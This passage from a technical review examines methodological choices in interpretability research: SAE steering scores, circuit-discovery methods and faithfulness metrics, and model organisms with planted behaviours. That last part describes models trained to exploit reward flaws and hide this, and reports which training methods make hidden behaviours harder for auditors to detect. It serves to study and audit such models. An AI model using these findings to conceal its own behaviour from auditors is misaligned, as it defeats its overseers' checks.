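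The study measured interpretability with the SAEBench score, averaged over 1,000 latents. For steering, it took 100 latents from each SAE and added each one's decoder direction to the model's activations while the model answered 10 instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The study tried six steering strengths, chose the best using five of the instructions and measured the score on the other five.

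They then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank coefficient is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total. It was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs agreed, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability is therefore a slightly useful guide for choosing between two SAEs for steering.

The strength of the relationship varied with sparsity:

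| L0, approximately | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank coefficient | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

With only 15 SAEs in each column, chance alone would usually give a value between −0.37 and 0.37, so only the first column's value is clearly different from zero. The negative values do not show that interpretability harms steering, but the fairly steady decline across the columns suggests an interaction. Interpretability would have looked like a much better guide to steering in a study that used only very sparse SAEs than in a study that used only dense ones. Wang and colleagues did not directly test the difference between the columns.

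The paper says it varies one axis (architecture, sparsity or model) at a time while holding the others fixed, but its group sizes show that each group fixes one axis and lets the other two vary. Each architecture's group has 18 SAEs, from six levels of L0 and three models. Each column in the table likewise mixes five architectures and three models. If SAEs for Qwen 2.5 3B were both more interpretable and easier to steer with than those for the Gemma models, the coefficient would be positive even if interpretability made no difference to steering within any one model.

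The 90 SAEs form a complete grid, so the data would allow a stricter test. For example, Wang and colleagues could compare the six SAEs that share a model and an architecture and differ only in sparsity, then average the results over the 15 such groups. Each group would be small, but only sparsity would vary within it.

Chanin's experiment with the shuffled decoder suggests one reason for the weak relationship. Automated interpretability scores depend only on the encoder, while steering adds a decoder direction, so a latent can be active on exactly the right texts and still have a decoder direction that steers poorly. Noise in either score would also pull the coefficient towards zero, and each SAE's steering score comes from only five test instructions per latent.

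The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE are better for steering, which a researcher choosing a latent needs to know.

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, with large gains on the other two models. They report that with latents chosen this way, the relationship between steering scores and interpretability vanished (coefficient −0.07).

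That last result relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage gain from the selection, not to how well the SAE steered afterwards. Suppose one SAE's steering score improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second steers better both before and after, but its gain is 100% and the first one's is 200%. Interpretability could predict steering perfectly among the selected latents and still have no relationship, or a negative one, with the percentage gain.

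## Choices in finding and testing circuits

Researchers also make many choices when they look for a circuit, the part of a model that carries out a particular task. Two groups studying the same task in the same model can find circuits that share almost no connections.

### From pairs of prompts to a circuit

The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). After a prompt such as "Anna and Paul sat down, and Paul handed a cup to", the model should continue with "Anna". Circuit discovery usually has six steps:

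1. Choose pairs of prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour. The corrupted prompt has the same form but different names, so it no longer points to Anna.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace the activation of one component with its value on the corrupted prompt. Researchers call this activation patching.
3. Measure how much a metric changes. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's.
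4. Combine each component's scores over many pairs.
5. Keep the components with the highest scores as the circuit.
6. Test the circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. This measure is the circuit's faithfulness.

Such pairs are easy to write for tasks built from templates. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that they are much harder to write for natural text or multi-step behaviour, which helps explain why so many studies use the same few tasks.

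The component in step 2 can be a node, such as an attention head, or an edge, which carries one node's output to a later node. Patching a node changes the output that every later node receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes that output for only one later node.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score from steps 2 and 3 as an indirect effect:

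S = Y(x, a(x′)) − Y(x, a(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, and a(x) is the component's activation on x. Y(x, a) is the metric when the model runs on x with that component's activation set to a. If patching lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, S is −2.

Exact scores need a separate run for every component and every pair. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 pairs would take over 32 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair to estimate the scores of all edges. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the metric at the clean prompt:

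S ≈ (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂Y/∂a

The edge attribution patching (EAP) estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly with the activation, but fails if the metric levels off. Suppose an activation falls from 4 to 0, and the metric equals the activation up to a maximum of 2. The metric falls from 2 to 0, so the true effect is −2 (many papers reverse the sign). But the metric is flat where the activation is 4, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

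EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). If the activation falls steadily along that line, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. The average is 0.5, and −4 × 0.5 gives the correct −2.

### The options at each step

| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Templates, number of pairs, how the corrupted prompt differs |
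| Intervention | Nodes or edges; zero, noise, mean or resampled values; all token positions or selected ones |
| Score | Exact patching, EAP or EAP-IG; logits, probabilities or the whole output distribution |
| Aggregation | Mean or median over pairs |
| Cut | Fixed number of edges, score threshold or step-by-step search |
| Test | All the intervention options again, plus the formula for faithfulness |

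Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies. No two used the same combination of settings.

The replacement value used in ablation partly determines which task a circuit is tested on. Zero ablation removes everything a component carries, whereas mean ablation and resample ablation (which uses the component's value on a corrupted prompt) remove only the information that varies between prompts. The correct answer to every IOI prompt is a name, so a circuit can pass a mean-ablation test without the components that make the model output a name, but it would need them under zero ablation.

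### Why the options interact

Miller and colleagues show how the replacement value affects which edges belong in the circuit of a tiny transformer whose program is known. The transformer reads a string of characters and outputs the share of x's so far. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact.

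Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, then tested three discovery algorithms that use resample ablation. All three seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit by resample ablation and had all three algorithms score edges, and all three then recovered it perfectly. The choice of ablation for discovery therefore interacts with the choice for testing, and a mismatch can make an algorithm look weaker than it is.

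The method of aggregating an edge's scores across prompts interacts with the mix of prompts. In an invented example, edge A scores 1 on the 40% of prompts that use one template and 0 on the rest, while edge B scores 0.3 on every prompt. The mean ranks A first (0.4 against 0.3), but the median ranks B first (0.3 against 0). If every prompt used the same template, the mean and the median would rank these two edges in the same order.

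The cut in step 5 can turn small changes in the scores into large changes in the circuit. If the cutoff falls among edges with nearly equal scores, a slightly different estimate swaps some of them in and out, which can change much of a ten-edge circuit.

### One circuit, many recovery scores

The main example in Miller and colleagues' study is an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers published in 2023. Those researchers reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference:

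recovery = (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference) × 100%

They had applied mean ablation to nodes, and ablated nodes in the circuit at every token position except the ones the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
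| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

When the test used edges and specific token positions, the median recovery was well above 100%. This variant is the closest test of what the circuit's discoverers proposed, because they described the circuit in terms of edges and positions. Miller and colleagues suggest that such a score would have made the discoverers less confident in the circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

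### How a score can exceed 100%

Recovery compares a circuit's performance with the full model's, and it can exceed 100% because some of the model's components push it away from the correct answer. Suppose helpful components add 5 to the logit difference and opposing ones subtract 2, so the full model's difference is 3. A circuit with only the helpful components has a difference of 5 and a recovery of 167%. Leaving out the opposing components makes the circuit better at the task than the full model, but also makes it a worse description of the model.

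A small denominator can have the same effect on single prompts. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the recoveries are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the full model's gives 98%. Miller and colleagues found recoveries of tens of thousands of per cent on some single prompts.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that these extremes are mostly harmless. In their experiments, the worst scores came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero, and the absolute gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts. On one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger circuit.

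That is a good reason not to compare circuits on single prompts. But it doesn't explain the high median in the IOI test, since a few extreme prompts barely affect a median. Missing opposing components are a more likely cause.

### The test can change which method wins

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with one seed and the same limit on circuit size. They tested each circuit with both patching from corrupted prompts and zero ablation. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. These are the results for five of the methods:

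| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Share of the published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a curved path between the inputs. It ties for first under patching but comes second to last of these five methods under zero ablation. CD-T, which traces the relevant part of each activation forward through the model, does best under zero ablation.

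CD-T's result also shows the risk of judging circuits by their resemblance to a published one. CD-T scores well on both tests, even though its 15 highest-scoring nodes include none of the 15 attention heads in the published circuit. Of CD-T's 15 nodes, 12 are MLPs, the other main part of each layer.

### Three shared edges out of 35

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits themselves change in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb) and Greater-Than (continuing with a later year than the one in the prompt).

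In one experiment they ran seven configurations of the EAP family on the same data and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. Three of the results for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned model, all from EAP-IG, were:

| Aggregation and ablation | Edges | Jaccard overlap with the typical circuit | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, mean ablation | 28 | 1 (the typical circuit) | 19% |
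| Sum, resample ablation | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Median, resample ablation | 10 | 0.086 | 20% |

The two circuits share 3 of their 35 distinct edges, and Méloux and colleagues describe this overlap of 0.086 as almost none. The circuits also differ in size, so the overlap would be only 0.357 even if the larger circuit contained all ten edges of the smaller one.

The second row shows a smaller effect. The two circuits have 16 and 28 edges, and an overlap of 0.571 means that the larger one contains all 16 edges of the smaller. Changing only the ablation therefore removed edges without adding any. Most of the disagreement appeared when the aggregation changed as well. The experiment has no run that combines the median with mean ablation, so nobody can calculate the interaction between the two options from these data.

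The other very low figure is 0.071, for IOI in the same model. One circuit has 9 edges and the other has 6, and they share only one. But each circuit's answer differs from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Neither circuit explains well how the model does the task, so their small overlap is weak evidence about whether good circuits would overlap.

Two of the seven configurations found the same six edges for IOI. The circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts in one configuration and 82% in the other, presumably because the tests used different ablations.

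Small circuits also make low overlaps look closer to chance than they are. In a model with 32,491 edges, random sets of 10 and 28 edges would share at least one edge less than 1% of the time, and the chance is lower still in the Llama models, which have more edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied all the options together on GPT-2 small, the 330 circuits for Greater-Than used only 464 different edges (1.4% of the model's total). But just 7 of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, so the methods chose from the same small part of the model but often chose different edges.

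### New samples and new wordings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the method fixed and changed the data. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and repeated the whole circuit discovery process on each. They also generated new datasets for the same tasks and paraphrased the prompts.

| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean disagreement with the model |
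|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The paraphrase row does not include subject–verb agreement, the task on which the Llama circuits did worst. For the five model–task combinations that all three rows cover, the overlaps are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but fairly robust to changes of wording. But it is odd that bootstrap datasets gave much lower overlaps than new datasets, since bootstrap datasets normally vary about as much as new samples of the same size. The circuits also differ in quality. For Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, the disagreement with the model is 66% under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. The original dataset probably differed from the new ones in size or content. If so, the bootstrap overlap of 0.561 partly reflects the choice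 of that dataset.

Stability also varies widely between models and tasks. In GPT-2 small, all 100 bootstrap circuits for subject–verb agreement were identical. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the mean overlap was 0.33.

To find the source of the instability, Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching scores for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean to 10%. Errors of that size rarely affect the strongest edges, but they can easily reorder edges near the cutoff.

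### A steadier estimate and its limit

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG averages gradients, which gives every point on the path equal weight even if the activation changes quickly in one stretch and hardly at all in another. In the earlier example, suppose the activation falls from 4 to 2 during the first three quarters of the path and from 2 to 0 in the last quarter. The gradient is then 0 for three quarters of the path and 1 for the rest, so EAP-IG gives −4 × 0.25 = −1 instead of −2.

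Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation over that step. If the activation falls by 2 while the gradient is 0 and by another 2 while the gradient is 1, CEAP gives the correct total of −2. Wu and colleagues prove that when a model's output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the true effect of patching them, whereas EAP-IG may not.

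The researchers tested CEAP on four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's or about as much, at similar faithfulness. A better estimate of importance can't help when two edges are equally important.

Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by prompt template, and they overlapped a lot within each group but almost not at all between groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may not exist.

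This result and the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts can both hold, because the two studies compare different things. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and such averages can be stable even if they blend several circuits. If they do blend circuits, the mean and the median can select different edges, as in the invented example of edges A and B. A researcher can check for blending by running the discovery on each template separately.

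### Different edges, same answers

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits did the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to give the next word. They made five versions of the task, four with words from a single frequency band, ranging from rarer to very common, and one with a mixture. They extracted circuits three times for each version in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

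The circuits were found with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps an edge only if removing it changes the model's output by more than a threshold. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which could suggest that the model handles rare words by a separate mechanism. But repeats within a band also differed, and in the largest model only 21–27% of a band's edges appeared in all three repeats.

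The differences had little effect on performance. A circuit's accuracy on the data from another repeat was 99–102% of its accuracy on its own data. Bayat Makou and colleagues also added the edges found in only one band's circuit to the edges common to all bands. This improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band that the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

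To check that their test could identify circuits that should not be interchangeable, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, they confirmed with separate ablations that the two rules relied on different components. Circuit overlap was 0.79 between repeats for the same rule and 0.21 between rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

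The result is convincing for this task, but any single circuit may be incomplete. In the largest model, circuits found using common words were right on only 72% of rarer words, while circuits found using rarer words were right on 92% of common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands and found that the model then gave the other prompt's answer. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so the result doesn't show that the earlier steps are the same.

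The test settings also affected the results. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its nodes, including edges that the discovery method rejected. Doing so raised the accuracy of the edges common to all bands by 0.22 to 0.85. With resample ablation, edges specific to a band helped that band more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

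The study also reverses a ranking from Seth and colleagues' comparison, in which EAP-IG scored 1.000 under patching and ACDC scored 0.208. When the circuits were the same size, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger Pythia models, and ACDC recovered 79–99%. Seth and colleagues selected a fixed number of nodes, which they say puts ACDC at a disadvantage because it chooses its own number of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues matched the number of edges to ACDC's choice, which favours ACDC. The task and models also differed, so neither study shows which method is better in general.

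Low overlap between the circuits found in repeat runs is weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms, but strong evidence against treating any one of those circuits as the only correct one. If half of the runs leave out a particular edge, the claim that this edge is essential is doubtful, but it can still be true that some small set of edges is enough for the task.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed any one of the 75 circuits and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell below 1%, so the circuits are not independent backups. They seem to share a necessary core and differ in which optional edges they include.

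### What a shared benchmark fixes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make discovery methods comparable. For circuits, it has four tasks and four language models, plus one model trained to contain a known circuit. Every clean prompt comes with fixed corrupted prompts, the metric is the logit difference, and the test uses resample ablation. Its faithfulness formula is:

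f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference for the circuit C, the full model N, or the model with everything ablated, ∅. If these values are 3, 4 and −4, then f is 7/8, or 87.5%, whereas the formula from the IOI study would give 3/4, or 75%. So a percentage from MIB and one from an older paper are not on the same scale.

MIB also calculates f at several circuit sizes instead of one, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and plots f against the share of edges. CPR is the area under this curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Outperforming the model therefore improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. If f were 1.4 over half of the range and 0.6 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0 and CMD 0.4.

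This replaces the choice of a circuit size with a choice of how much weight to give each size. Because the horizontal axis is the share of edges, circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the area, and those with less than 1% account for 1%. Circuits small enough for a person to study, such as those with 3 to 33 edges in Méloux and colleagues' experiment, hardly affect the score.

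The results of a 2025 competition on MIB show how much the fixed settings matter. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report scores for EAP with mean and with resample ablation during discovery, while the test always used resample ablation. For IOI, the scores were:

| Model and score | EAP with mean ablation | EAP with resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
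| GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small, CPR (higher is better) | 0.29 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CPR (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Resample ablation does better on CMD for both models, as expected when discovery matches the test. On CPR, it does better for GPT-2 but worse for Qwen. Mean ablation was slightly better at identifying the true edges in the model with a known circuit (0.78 against 0.73 for resample ablation, where 1 is perfect). This result covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that the setting that the benchmark scores higher is not always the best at finding the true edges.

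The competition also had different winners on different metrics. Arad and colleagues single out the CMD scores of one entry, which repeatedly resampled the data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. Another entry, which averaged the scores of four discovery methods, did best on CPR. Its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, so its circuits far outperformed the model they were meant to describe. CMD is therefore the better metric for researchers who want to explain the model.

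Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted prompts largely define the task and that no choice of metric is perfect, and they don't claim to have found the right settings. MIB fixes these choices so that a difference between two entries comes from the discovery methods, which is an improvement over papers that each use their own test. The ranking might still change under another ablation. Checking this would take fairly little compute, because participants upload their edge scores or finished circuits, so the organisers could retest the same entries with mean and zero ablation without repeating the discovery.

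## The models and datasets on which interpretability methods are tested

A benchmark such as MIB also fixes the models and tasks on which it compares methods. This choice is itself an option, and it can determine which method looks best. A method may easily find a hidden behaviour in one model but miss it in another that behaves the same way, because the two models learned it differently.

### Models with a planted behaviour

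To test whether a method can uncover hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. They usually make one by training a model to do something unusual, and call it a planted-behaviour model or model organism. Anthropic trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to exploit flaws in the scoring of AI responses and to hide this, then released it as a testbed for auditing methods. AuditBench is a collection of models with planted behaviours such as secret loyalties. According to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, these models are trained on synthetic documents, then trained further to make them less likely to confess.

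Most such training is narrow, meaning that nearly every example concerns the planted behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly trained models. They ran unrelated web text through each model before and after the narrow training and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference on the first five tokens revealed the topic of the training. A language-model agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models using at most five test prompts, compared with 39% for an agent without it, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, since for models trained to hold false beliefs the agent only had to name the topic. Under a stricter standard that required details, the agents succeeded for 30% and 1% of the models, respectively.

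Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference between it and the original model, and replaced that part with its value in the original model. Predictions of the narrow training data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two. Broad chat training left little or no such trace, so a method that relies on these traces could do well on models with planted behaviour and fail on behaviour that arises in normal training.

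One recommended way to reduce the traces left by narrow training is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones greatly reduced the traces. It also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have faded partly because the beliefs were weaker.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the two by comparing models that show a behaviour about equally often. They first released the study in July 2026 and later extended it to 61 models. The planted behaviours are harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. The base models are OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. There are seven training methods:

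| Training method | Training data | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc DPO | Pairs of responses, of which the preferred one shows the behaviour | With and without unrelated data |
| Transcripts | Conversations that show the behaviour | With and without unrelated data |
| Synthetic documents | Articles and other texts that convey the behaviour indirectly | With and without unrelated data |
| Integrated DPO | Response pairs added to a general preference dataset, as less than 2.5% of it | One |

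Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one response over another. The first three methods add a separate stage after normal training. Integrated DPO instead trains the behaviour during the normal preference-training stage, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

These choices give 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with data from a different source.

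Szablewski and colleagues measured strength as the share of responses to relevant prompts that showed the behaviour, according to a language-model judge. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models in each group had similar rates. On 435 new prompts, the OLMo models in the main comparison had these rates:

| Behaviour | Before planting | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3% | 23–31% |
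| Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Submarines | 21% | 75–81% |

They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts and that a language model could not guess it from ordinary responses. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so the main results leave out document training for that behaviour.

The matching is less close for Italian food than the raw rates suggest. They range from 9.2% to 14.5%, but the highest is almost twice as far above the starting rate of 3% as the lowest. Matching the behaviour also required different amounts of training. The OLMo submarine models needed 368 examples with unmixed post-hoc DPO and 3,040 with mixed transcripts.

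### The most readable model keeps changing

The study compared four methods, all of which can start from the difference between the activations of the planted-behaviour model and those of an earlier version of it:

| Method | What it does with the difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A language model trained to interpret activations describes it, and another model guesses the behaviour | Share of guesses judged correct |
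| Steering | The researcher adds it to the activations during writing, and a language model guesses the behaviour from the changed text | Relevance of the guess, from 1 to 5 |
| Logit lens | Converts it into token probabilities | Total probability of tokens related to the behaviour |
| Jacobian lens | Does the same after correcting for changes in representation between layers | As for the logit lens |

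The two lenses get an easier test, because the judge that picks out the related tokens already knows the behaviour.

The first version of the study had 54 models. Among models with the same behaviour, the most readable scored between 1.2 and 20.4 times as high as the least readable. This range covers oracles, steering and the logit lens, and excludes scores too low to distinguish from noise. In the extended study, oracle accuracy ranged from zero to over 90% across all the models.

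The logit lens scores at OLMo's final layer show how the best training method depends on the behaviour:

| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0% | 0.01% | 3.4% |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 0.01% | 0.98% | 9.5% |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 0% | 0.01% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
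| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | Left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | Left out |

A different model scores highest on each behaviour. Many of the small values are probably noise. The submarine scores are large, but they depend on the layer. One layer earlier, the unmixed transcript model scored 0.3% and the unmixed DPO model 10.1%, which reverses their order. The Jacobian lens can't serve as an independent check on the table because it is identical to the logit lens at the final layer.

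The base model can also affect how training methods rank. Szablewski and colleagues compared the rankings on OLMo and Gemma using two interpretability methods, oracles and steering, and two behaviours, one involving submarines and the other Italian food. The two models gave similar rankings for oracles on submarines and steering on Italian food, but substantially different rankings for the other two combinations. Whether a ranking carries over to another base model therefore depends on both the behaviour and the interpretability method.

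Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour, even at a one-to-one ratio with the narrow data. In the first version, mixing lowered oracle accuracy in four comparisons and raised it in two. This weakens the case for mixing as a remedy, although some of the compared runs also differ in other ways. In the Italian-food column, mixed DPO scores about 80 times as high as unmixed DPO, but the mixed run also used ten times the learning rate, an eighth of the batch size and a tenth as many examples.

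The source of the training data had a more consistent effect. With every method tested, submarine models trained on fully synthetic response pairs were less readable than those trained on rewritten real ones. The order of the data hardly mattered, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only on the cake models, whose scores were mostly low and had little room to vary.

### Harder models are not always more realistic

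Models trained with integrated DPO were often the least readable, or close to it, under oracles and steering. This supports the suspicion that the usual planted-behaviour models are too easy. The study also distilled planted-behaviour models by training a clean copy of the other base model on their responses, which usually made the behaviour even harder to find. It includes 96 of these distilled models, again roughly matched in strength.

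The students also learned from transcripts in a separate stage after normal training, so that kind of training doesn't by itself make a behaviour easy to read. One possible reason for the difference is that Szablewski and colleagues kept all of the teachers' responses to relevant prompts, including those without the behaviour. Responses from a teacher that favours Italian food 12% of the time would show the preference far less often than transcripts chosen to show it. Students of teachers that were only instructed to show the behaviour were easier to read, but some of these students also revealed it in ordinary responses.

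The results depended heavily on access to the earlier version of the model. For the unmixed transcript model of submarines, the final-layer logit lens score was 68.7% using the difference between the two models' activations, and about 0.001% using only the activations of the model with the planted behaviour. An auditor often has no clean earlier version to compare with.

The first version of the study included SAEs among the four methods, but the extended version moves them to an appendix. Szablewski and colleagues used a public SAE for one layer of Gemma and counted how many of the most affected latents had descriptions related to the behaviour. They estimated the noise by applying the judge for one behaviour to models with a different behaviour. Only one of 12 models scored above the noise, and barely (0.062 against 0.057). On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models scored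 above the noise, but an auditor would already have to know the topic to choose such prompts. The result is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because it covers one SAE with automatically written descriptions and the noise estimate is based on seven scores.

Models of about one billion parameters may be too small for behaviours such as deception, and a habit of mentioning submarines is a distant substitute for them. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, the builder of another collection judged its deceptive models too simple for the results to transfer to current systems. In a blog post on *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers add that their models may still differ in behaviour in ways that a single rate doesn't capture, and that even integrated DPO probably differs from fully realistic training. They advise against treating any single model's result as meaningful.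 AuditBench also varies its training methods, but Szablewski and colleagues say it doesn't match the strength of the behaviour across models, which makes differences between them harder to interpret.

### Probes for code correctness

Datasets can interact with methods in the same way. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the input from a model's activations. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested probes that judge whether a program is correct. The simplest version takes the difference between two averages:

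v = (mean activation on correct programs) − (mean activation on incorrect programs)

score = h · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation on a new program, and a higher score should mean that the program is more likely to be correct. The alternative, principal component analysis (PCA), uses the direction along which the differences between paired programs vary most. In the test, the probe scores four candidate programs for a task and succeeds if the correct one scores highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

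Ribeiro and colleagues tried 576 configurations. They varied the way of computing v, the prompt wording, the source of the training programs, the language model, the benchmark, and whether h comes from the last token or is an average over the response. With the mean difference and a neutral prompt, the four language models had these accuracies:

| Activation | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
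| Last token | 48–54% | 65–75% |
| Average over the response | 71–77% | 50–64% |

A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks would recommend the wrong setting for the other. An earlier study had used PCA and the last token, a configuration that reached only 40–43% on BigCodeBench.

For probes trained and tested on programs from the same benchmark, Ribeiro and colleagues divided the variance in accuracy among the options and all their combinations. The terms that involve the benchmark account for about 47% of the variance, partly because they make up 32 of the 63 terms. The benchmark's main effect is below 1%, so almost all of the 47% comes from interactions between the benchmark and the other options. The two benchmarks are about equally hard on average, but different settings work best on each. Only the advantage of the mean difference over PCA held on both.

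They also trained probes on correct programs paired with copies that contained one artificial bug. On BigCodeBench, these probes reached 83% on new pairs of the same kind but only 20% when choosing among the benchmark's four candidates. Probes trained on real failed attempts reached 57%. Evidently, an artificial bug can be easy to detect for reasons that don't apply to natural mistakes, and the same worry applies to planted behaviours.

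### When SAE scores reflect the model underneath

*ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng, presented at ICML 2026) trained 60 SAEs on the activations of five image models that had the same basic architecture but different kinds of training. The choice of image model explained over 60% of the variance on five of seven metrics, and over 90% on three of those. The SAEs' own settings mattered more than the choice of image model only for reconstruction error.

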